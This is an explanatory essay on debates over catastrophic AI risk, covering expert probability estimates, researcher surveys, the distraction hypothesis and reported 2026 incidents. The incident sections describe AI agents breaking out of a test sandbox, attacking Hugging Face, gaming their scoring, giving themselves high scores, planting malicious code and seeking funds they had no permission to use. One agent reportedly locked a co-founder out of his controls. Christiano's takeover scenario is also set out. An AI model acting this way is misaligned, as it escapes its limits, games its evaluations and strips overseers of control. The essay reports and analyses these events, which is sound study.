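Resilience also helps against human attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often can't detect whether someone will use its work for harm. A request for a friendly email to an employee might come from a colleague or a fraudster, so a good spam filter may prevent more fraud than restrictions on the model. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that they also want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy. If one agent always fails at the same kind of task and another fails at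 random, users can plan only for the first agent's failures, even if both agents complete 80 percent of their tasks.

Resilience is difficult because many organisations have to act. In October 2026 a leak revealed a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, a day before the fix was available. Zvi expected that many small websites would never recover. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. They consider this a reason to improve ordinary policymaking, not to let governments restrict what AI companies release.

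### How the sceptics responded to 2026

LeCun had "zero concerns" about that year's break-ins, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He called them "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. Toby Walsh, who signed the October letter on containment, partly agrees. Arab48 reports that he thinks isolating the tests and giving the agents fewer permissions could have prevented some of the incidents.

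LeCun did not sign that letter, and Reuters' report on it quotes no reason from him. His view of the incidents is hardly enough reason not to sign, because the letter asks for better engineering. He may have seen the proposed international body as a step towards the centralised control he fears, but this is a guess.

He also told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Some fellow sceptics disagree. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* rejects forecasts of doom and finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but notes that they violated instructions and covered up cheating. Its two writers, who have spent their careers challenging apocalyptic claims about the environment, conclude that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

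The known incidents may have been "totally preventable," but that description may be too optimistic for future ones. In *AISN #78*, the Center for AI Safety expects robust containment to take years because AI is improving much faster than computer security. A company can fix the vulnerability that one model used, but it can't easily prove that a model that is better at hacking won't find another.

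LeCun also called Amodei "deluded" and blamed effective altruism, a philosophical movement concerned with doing the most good, for spreading paranoia inside AI companies. He thinks warnings of extinction are the worst marketing campaign imaginable. This seems to conflict with his suspicion that companies benefit from such warnings, although a warning could frighten customers and still help a company influence legislators.

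Narayanan and Kapoor have moved closer to people who expect rapid change. In November 2025 they and three forecasters who think AI could transform the world within a decade published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. Both groups agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems by itself. They supported outside audits and wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, though they still think it probably won't arrive soon.

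## What experts estimate and how they read the 2026 incidents

Much of the disagreement over guardrails comes from different views of how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of ending humanity may accept a very expensive halt to AI development, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million would rather spend the effort on harms that are already happening. Many researchers have published estimates, but these are hard to compare because they often answer different questions.

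### What a stated probability means

An estimate of the chance of human extinction reflects how strongly someone believes it will happen, and it can't be checked against a record as a weather forecast can. If it rains on about one in ten of the days when a weather service forecasts a 10 percent chance of rain, those forecasts are well calibrated. Extinction could happen only once, and nobody would be alive afterward to check the estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, so it is hard to know how far to trust their predictions.

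A useful estimate specifies an outcome, a period and a condition. The outcome matters because people use the word "catastrophe" for very different events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that, if business continued as usual, 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study's examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single hurricane can cause losses that large, so these probabilities are not directly comparable with estimates of extinction.

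The period matters because small risks accumulate. A risk of 1 percent a year comes to about 26 percent over 30 years, so two people with the same beliefs can give very different numbers if they are estimating over different periods. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without specifying a period, as Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimated a chance of more than 10 percent within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

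The condition is usually an assumption about what people will do. Klainerman also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 percent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who accepted that figure but expected governments to act could think extinction quite unlikely.

### Hinton's and Christiano's figures

In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). *The Problem* quotes him suggesting 10 percent within 20 years as a reasonable number to give governments, and putting the "existential threat" at more than 50 percent in April 2024. He said at the time that the higher figure was his own view, while 10 to 20 percent also allowed for the opinions of people who disagreed with him. In September 2026 he told the BBC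 that a 10 percent risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

Paul Christiano's estimates cover a much shorter period. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots like ChatGPT practical, and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, he put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three. Christiano (2026) says in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that these numbers express his subjective beliefs and do not come from a precise model.

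If Hinton's risk were spread evenly over 30 years, it would be between 1 and 2 percent for any three years. Christiano's 15 percent is roughly seven to fourteen times as high. Some of the gap exists because Hinton's estimate is for extinction, while Christiano's is for permanently losing control of AI, which people could survive. Christiano thinks most people could die, which is still short of extinction. Hinton may also expect the danger to come early in the 30 years. After hearing Christiano's lectures in November, he called the possibility of a takeover within 18 months terrifying.

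Christiano gave those lectures in Toronto on three evenings from 9 November. Wiblin (2026) reproduces them in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He called the risk of a takeover within three years high, but said nobody has a model or a set of similar past events from which to calculate it.

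He also said that if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He expects a much lower risk because he doesn't think they will go that fast. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reported the coin flip without the condition, which makes his estimate appear to have more than tripled in two months.

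Both figures can be right. For example, the risk might be 50 percent if companies go as fast as possible and 6 percent otherwise. If there is a one in five chance that they go as fast as possible, the overall risk is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 6, or about 15 percent, the same as his September figure.

A week later Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He had probably become more worried since September, when his figure was 4 percent, but by less than a rise from 4 to 10 percent would imply. In terms of ratios, his September figure was already closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, because 4 percent is four times 1 percent, while 10 percent is only two and a half times 4 percent.

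### Christiano's argument

In his lectures, Christiano started from how companies train AI agents. Companies reward the agents for high scores, so the agents learn to cheat when that is the easiest way to score well. If developers punish the cheating they catch, the agents sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. An agent that pursues a high score would benefit from controlling whatever measures its performance, and might come to treat people as the main obstacle.

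He then argued that such agents could soon be strong enough to win. One reason is the intelligence explosion that Hinton, Bengio and others described in their September paper. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports two of his signs of rapid progress. By November, AI did acceptable work on about 40 percent of a set of freelance jobs that would each take a person around 10 hours, up from less than 2 percent a year earlier. He also thought AI had achieved more in mathematics in October than in the previous decade. He had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from about half to about two-thirds, though he had little confidence in the data.

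In his scenario, AI systems take control of a company, spread across the internet, recruit human allies and absorb other companies until people can no longer compete.

Mathematics may be a poor guide to AI research, because a computer can check a proof quickly while testing a new training method may take a lot of computing power. Christiano grants that AI research is "messier" and more limited by computing power, but says it receives far more attention and money, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). A more basic difficulty is the step from wanting a high score on a test to wanting control of everything. Agents have gone part of the way, and Christiano gives reasons why they might go further, but nobody has seen a system try to take control of everything.

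Outsiders also can't examine some of the evidence. Christiano said that three METR researchers had reached a conclusion similar to his after spending weeks with Anthropic's private data, but could not publish the results.

According to Infobae, Gizmodo cautioned that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgent warnings make this easier, but thought it cynical to leave the matter there. Christiano himself runs a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. But BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that he puts its chance of success closer to 10 percent than to 50, an estimate unlikely to attract donors.

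In the lectures he called for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. He told Patel that developers should immediately stop improving their training algorithms, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. If they later slowed down for safety, whoever had stolen the algorithms could race ahead. Fixing the security could take 6 to 12 months. He admitted that few people share his view.

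### What surveys of researchers found

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its fourth survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

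The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, but some people gave very high numbers, which raised the average to 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The main question included no time period or condition, so some people may have been thinking of the next decade and others of the next thousand years.

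The median had doubled from 5 percent in 2023. But the average had risen only about two points, from the 16.2 percent that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for the earlier survey. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a median can jump between them when a small share of respondents change their answers. Question wording also makes a large difference. Respondents gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098.

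Half the respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, but only 34 percent said a slower pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Another 34 percent chose a faster pace and 29 percent the current one. The survey probably includes too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less, and this may lower the estimates. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that, in 25 interviews with leading researchers, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. All the AI Impacts respondents answered more than a year before the 2026 incidents.

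RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when more than 4,000 researchers were asked an open question, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry, while 11 percent named malicious use. The two surveys are compatible, even though their results look opposed, because a researcher can think extinction has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something more likely.

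The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39.2 percent wanted frontier development to slow down, 15.7 percent wanted a temporary pause, and 25.5 percent wanted to keep the current pace. It also reports that 30.4 percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But when asked about the greatest danger over the next ten years, 37.9 percent chose human misuse and 20.4 percent chose AI pursuing unintended goals.

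Chance alone could have shifted these results considerably. For a random sample, the usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of people. With 103 people and a share near one half, the margin is about 10 percentage points, so the 55 percent who wanted a slowdown or pause could represent about 45 to 65 percent of researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) correctly reports that more than half of those questioned took this view, but the same may not be true of the field.

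Self-selection could matter more. The formula assumes that everyone was equally likely to take part, but worried researchers may be more likely to answer a survey about the dangers of AI. If people who wanted a slowdown or pause were twice as likely to respond, a survey would show 55 percent support in a field where only 38 percent wanted one. A larger sample would not correct this. AI Impacts' sampling error is only about 2.5 points, but nine in ten of the people it invited didn't answer, and nobody knows how their views compare.

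The effect can be large. Before an event on existential risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Their average estimate of the risk was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' 16.2 percent. The slight change to the question and more than two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but people who attend such an event are also much more likely to be worried about the risk.

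Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts more precisely how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction before 2050, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. The highest answers, between 60 and 80 percent, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and some thought too little was known to give a number. An average would leave out this last group, although their answer may be the most defensible.

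*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models were trained on text that includes researchers' own estimates, so their agreement with the researchers adds little evidence.

### What happened in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had removed their usual safeguards and put them in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one broke out and attacked Hugging Face without being told to. The Center for AI Safety reports that they also hacked other companies and compromised data belonging to another company's customer. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July, several days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

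OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick it. Earlier accounts, including the Center for AI Safety's, had said they were trying to steal the answers. The difference matters because an agent that understands the scoring may be able to cheat repeatedly without getting caught, while stolen answers help with only one test.

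According to Christiano, the agents had learned that cheating was the quickest way to finish their tasks and that they would lose marks if evaluators noticed. In less than a week, they had taken over parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high scores.

Anthropic found three break-ins by Claude models in its own records, the earliest from April. One of the models placed malicious code in a software repository and also tried to reach funds it had no permission to use. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to a *Bloomberg* report carried by Insider.gr.

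The damage was limited, and Christiano himself described "very small-scale harms". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades such events by how badly they affect people and how hard they are to interrupt. The attack on Hugging Face would rank low on both scales, because nobody was hurt and OpenAI could shut the agents down once it knew about them. It would have ranked higher if the agents had hidden for longer or attacked a hospital.

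### Escape from control or engineering failure

Christiano and the Center for AI Safety see the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems are beginning to escape human control. LeCun blames badly designed sandboxes, while Nguyen and her colleagues blame managers who ignored warnings. These explanations are compatible, because a weak sandbox explains how the agents got out but not why they tried.

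Part of the dispute is over how to define loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) uses the term for a model that breaks its limits so completely that an operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". OpenAI did not constrain its agents for several days, but it probably could have if its staff had acted on the alerts. By this definition, the attack was closer to negligence than to loss of control.

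Christiano is mainly concerned about what would happen if the AI systems of 2028 failed in the same way. Such a failure could cause a catastrophe only if AI became much more capable and developers failed to fix the problem. His critics can accept that AI will improve and still expect engineers to fix the problem, as they have fixed failures in other technologies.

People can agree on every fact about the July attack and still disagree about the risk, because they start from different estimates and differ on how surprising the attack would have been if AI were fairly easy to control. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent probability to the theory that highly capable AI will try to escape human control, and thinks the attack was three times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability from 10 to 25 percent. A sceptic who started at 1 percent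 and also thought the attack three times as likely would move only to about 3 percent. Someone who thinks careless companies would have had such an accident either way has no reason to change their estimate.

Later evidence could help more, because the two explanations lead to different predictions. If poor engineering was the main cause, escapes should become rare once companies isolate their tests properly, even as models improve. They should also occur mostly in hacking tests, where developers have removed the safeguards and asked for aggressive behaviour. If the main cause was the goals models learn in training, more capable models should keep looking for ways out of better sandboxes, hide their attempts more skilfully and do the same in ordinary work.

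To separate these explanations, researchers need to count attempted escapes rather than successful ones, because a stronger sandbox would reduce successes even if models tried just as often. They could place an obvious weakness in a sandbox, give several generations of models the same task and record how often each tries to exploit the weakness. If attempts fell as developers improved their training, that would support the view that ordinary engineering will work. If attempts rose among newer models despite efforts to prevent this, that would support Christiano's view.

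Anthropic has begun to collect evidence of this kind. Zvi reports that in November 2026 the company released Siren, which tests whether agents can or will try to escape from 26 sandboxes when tempted, and what makes escapes more likely. Because models may behave differently when tested, researchers would have to compare the results with logs from normal use that the agents can't alter.

Incidents outside tests can be just as hard to interpret. Zvi quotes a report from Sy Campos, whose company is building a security product. Campos says a content filter stopped the lead agent in the company's group of agents after a co-founder asked about an old software vulnerability. Another agent, running OpenAI's Astra 6.2, then took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked the co-founder out of his main means of controlling them. The filter doesn't explain why that agent locked him out. If similar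 cases became common in everyday use, it would be harder to blame them on badly built tests.

The register of containment failures that scientists requested in October would record escapes like July's. It would leave out attempts that a sandbox stopped, unless developers had to report those too.

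## Whether concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms

According to the distraction hypothesis, concern about extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Someone who accepts this can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still think that even accurate warnings about superintelligence do harm. If the hypothesis is wrong, people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms could support many of each other's proposals.

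The best-known version of the hypothesis appeared in Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* in June 2023, four weeks after the statement on extinction risk. The journal's editors argued that imagining AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also complained that "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominates the debate. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told the journal that letters from industry leaders limit who counts as an expert.

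The editors wanted later consultations, including Britain's AI summit that autumn, to invite researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes this request and argues that the editors dismissed the fear of highly capable AI without engaging with it.

### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues turn the editorial and similar articles into an argument with two premises. The first is that discussing existential risk has four effects:

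1. Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
2. Technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while asking to regulate themselves.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Political leaders concentrate on laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise links these effects to the conclusion: if they occur, the discussion distracts people from the harm AI does today.

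Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of catastrophe, since ChatGPT attracted investors and also made people worry about what might come next. They are probably right about most of the money. But the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave the danger of AI as one of their reasons for starting those companies, so fear of catastrophe did lead to some investment.

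AI executives probably owe their influence in the debate to their money and position rather than to their warnings about extinction. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy on their products, and they usually played down the dangers. Kak's complaint still stands, because executives can take up too much of the debate whatever the reason. The remedy would be to invite other people, which would not require anyone to stop discussing extinction.

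The evidence on how companies steer discussion is mixed. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, so the company was not ignoring present problems. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation. Yet a company can ask for rules on future AI while resisting rules on what it already sells. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that powerful future models should need a licence, and a month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken rules that would have applied to its existing products.

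The fourth effect has the least support. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses.

The claim that concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms assumes that people have a fixed amount of attention to give to AI. But someone who starts reading about AI because they worry about extinction may go on to read about deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis in which Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew as talk of existential risk increased, and organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding. This evidence is weaker than it looks because ChatGPT made people more interested in almost everything about AI, so interest in present harms might have grown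 even faster without the talk of extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, engineers who remove biased and abusive text from training data could make a chatbot less offensive, but that work might do little to prevent loss of control and would leave them less time for work that does.

### Price's reply to *Nature*

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and had argued for studying catastrophic risks long before ChatGPT.

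Price uses commercial aviation as a guide. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. If three of those 36.5 million flights have serious accidents, the risk is about one in 12 million per flight, which Price rounds to one in 10 million. People accept this risk to the lives on one aircraft, so he treats it as a very rough upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, an estimate that might seem to dismiss the danger, is ten times Price's limit.

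The aviation figure is a risk per flight, but it isn't clear what would count as one flight for AI. It could be the release of one model, a year of development or the whole future of the technology. A limit of one in 10 million would be far stricter if it covered the whole future than if it covered each release.

Pineau's complaint, that even a tiny probability outweighs everything else if the harm is extreme enough, applies here too. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. He answers the objection that these are only opinions by saying that people often have to act on informed judgement. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. Like the AI experts, the engineers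 had no large trials to go on. Price acknowledges, though, that the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had designed the part that failed, but nobody has designed a superintelligence.

Price concludes that people who want to set the risk aside need to be extremely confident, and that *Nature*'s editors had no basis for such confidence when they wrote of "fearmongering narratives". This is a good reply to their dismissal of the risk, but it doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis, because a risk can deserve attention and still receive too much. Price accepts that time and money are limited, but he thinks specialising in one kind of risk would waste them, since the same regulators will have to deal with both kinds.

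### What the headline experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

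In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be. Not every experiment included all three questions. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read the existential headlines differed from those of the control group.

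| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
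| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually count a result as significant if P is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and about three of 69 tests would pass that threshold by chance even if every effect were zero.

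The existential headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, with a rise of 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7 percent of the scale's range. In Study 1, the same headlines also made people think AI more capable of causing present harms, which is the opposite of what distraction would do.

The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the best evidence for the distraction hypothesis. It is about 5 percent of the range of the 1-to-10 scale. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the 0.05 threshold for significance, which is not a good reason to dismiss it. The stronger reason for doubt is that the same question produced a small rise in Study 3.

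The unadjusted P value for that rise was 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.18 to +0.40. Study 3 is therefore hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42, but it doesn't rule out a fall of 0.1. The answers might also have been affected by differences between the studies. Study 2 included Britons, and its participants rated one statement about each kind of outcome, while those in Study 3 rated all the statements.

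The paper's title thus slightly overstates the finding, which is described more carefully in the text as no consistent evidence of distraction. People in Study 3 did think AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

A single exposure to five headlines also can't show the effect of seeing such headlines for years. By February 2024 the extinction warnings had been in the news for months, so many people in the control group had probably seen them already. If the warnings had distracted people from present harms in 2023, the experiments would have missed most of the effect.

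Ratings may also be the wrong measure of displacement, because a person can rate every danger higher at once, while a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose which danger to address. Most participants had no say in what a summit discussed or which researchers received grants.

### Summits, guidelines and money

Governments could neglect present harms even if the public did not. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers on the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories and found a substantial body of work on bias and discrimination. They argue, however, that Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and a G7 process on AI launched that year gave priority to speculative catastrophes. They call this mismatch between research and policy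 a "visibility gap".

They measured only one side of this gap, because they counted what researchers had written but not what governments discussed. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at the summit was mainly about frontier AI, but it did mention bias and privacy. Swoboda and colleagues think an international meeting will naturally concentrate on global dangers, as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than air pollution. But present harms cross borders too. For example, workers in Kenya had to read violent text to label it for OpenAI, an American company.

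The summit may even have drawn attention to present harms. On its first day, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, argued in a speech in London that a faulty algorithm is an existential threat to an elderly man if it causes him to lose his health cover. More people probably heard her argument because of the summit.

In *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues classified 200 sets of AI guidelines from institutions in 37 countries by the problems that had prompted them. About 47 percent were mainly about problems with current AI, 52 percent covered both current and longer-term problems, and 2 percent were only about the long term. A document that discussed lost jobs or environmental damage could count as covering both without mentioning extinction.

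Almost two-thirds of the documents date from 2017 to 2019, so they show what institutions worried about before the extinction warnings. To test the distraction hypothesis, someone would have to classify guidelines written since 2023 in the same way and see whether the share about current AI had fallen. One earlier reviewer, Thilo Hagendorff, complained that the guidelines he read barely discussed long-term risks, which is the opposite of *Nature*'s complaint.

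Funding should provide better evidence of displacement, because money spent on one purpose can't also be spent on another. In 2023 the British government committed £100 million to a taskforce on frontier AI. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI projects on matters such as democratic rights, workers and accountability. But these totals alone don't show whether displacement occurred, because either sum might have been larger without the other, or might never have existed.

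Whether spending on catastrophic risks takes money from work on present harms depends on where that money would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI, also funded malaria prevention and farm animal welfare work. Its AI grants may have taken money from those causes rather than from research on biased algorithms.

Some present harms may also receive little research for reasons unrelated to concern about extinction. According to *Brainrot* (2026), companies prioritize risks that the law covers, such as discrimination and hate speech, as well as risks that affect their profits or are easy to identify. Damage to users' thinking and mental health is harder to identify. If this explanation is right, a new legal duty would help these users more than ending warnings about extinction would.

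At least one institution did drop a present harm from its focus. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. But the government wanted it to concentrate on national security and crime, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which are also a present harm. The change fits Gebru's worry about treating AI as a security issue better than it fits the distraction hypothesis.

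### Two research communities

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom work together. AI safety researchers study how to control very capable systems, while AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and the effects of systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the gap between the two fields in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

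Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to select those about safety or ethics, which left 6,442. About 45 percent of these contained only safety keywords, 46 percent only ethics keywords and 9 percent both. Among authors who wrote at least two of these papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same category.

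Roytburg and Miller also counted how many steps it takes to get from one researcher to another through shared papers. Of the pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent were connected within five steps. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5 percent, so the separation is real but moderate.

Their claim that a few people hold the two fields together is weaker. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest routes between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9 percent when the labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from some researchers having many more co-authors than others. Of the repeat authors, 51 percent had used keywords from both fields, which means many of them at least write about both subjects.

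A division between researchers doesn't show that one group takes resources from the other. The two groups produced almost equal numbers of papers. Together they account for only about 6 percent of the papers at those conferences, so both compete for researchers' time mainly with other AI research. But the division can affect the advice governments receive, because an official who consults people from one network may never meet anyone from the other.

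### Attempts to join the two concerns

Some philosophers think the two concerns overlap more than the dispute suggests. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, which gradually weaken a society. The society might then collapse after a shock it could once have survived.

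The computer scientists Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made a similar argument before ChatGPT appeared, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). They borrowed the idea of a risk factor, which makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it might not destroy humanity but could lead the countries involved to build and use worse weapons. They suggested that existing AI could also be a risk factor, by intensifying an arms race between states or making false information harder to detect. If people couldn't agree on whether a pandemic was real, for instance, they would find it harder to stop it.

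This gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about disinformation and surveillance even if superintelligence never arrives. But neither account says how large the added risk is, and almost any harm could be part of a chain of events that ends in collapse. Critics like Gebru may also reject the reasoning, because a wrongful arrest matters for what it does to the person arrested, whether or not it makes extinction more likely.

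Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose to unite the fields by redefining AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI systems. Many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice the field treats work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal and reserves the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems.

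Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, research on social harms belongs to AI safety, and people who study those harms should take part in political discussions of it. A government that accepted the definition would have to invite these researchers to any summit on AI safety, as *Nature*'s editors asked. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want each project judged by how much harm it is likely to prevent. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave harm from false information an average severity of 3.44 out of 5, close to the 3.49 they gave harm from AI with dangerous capabilities.

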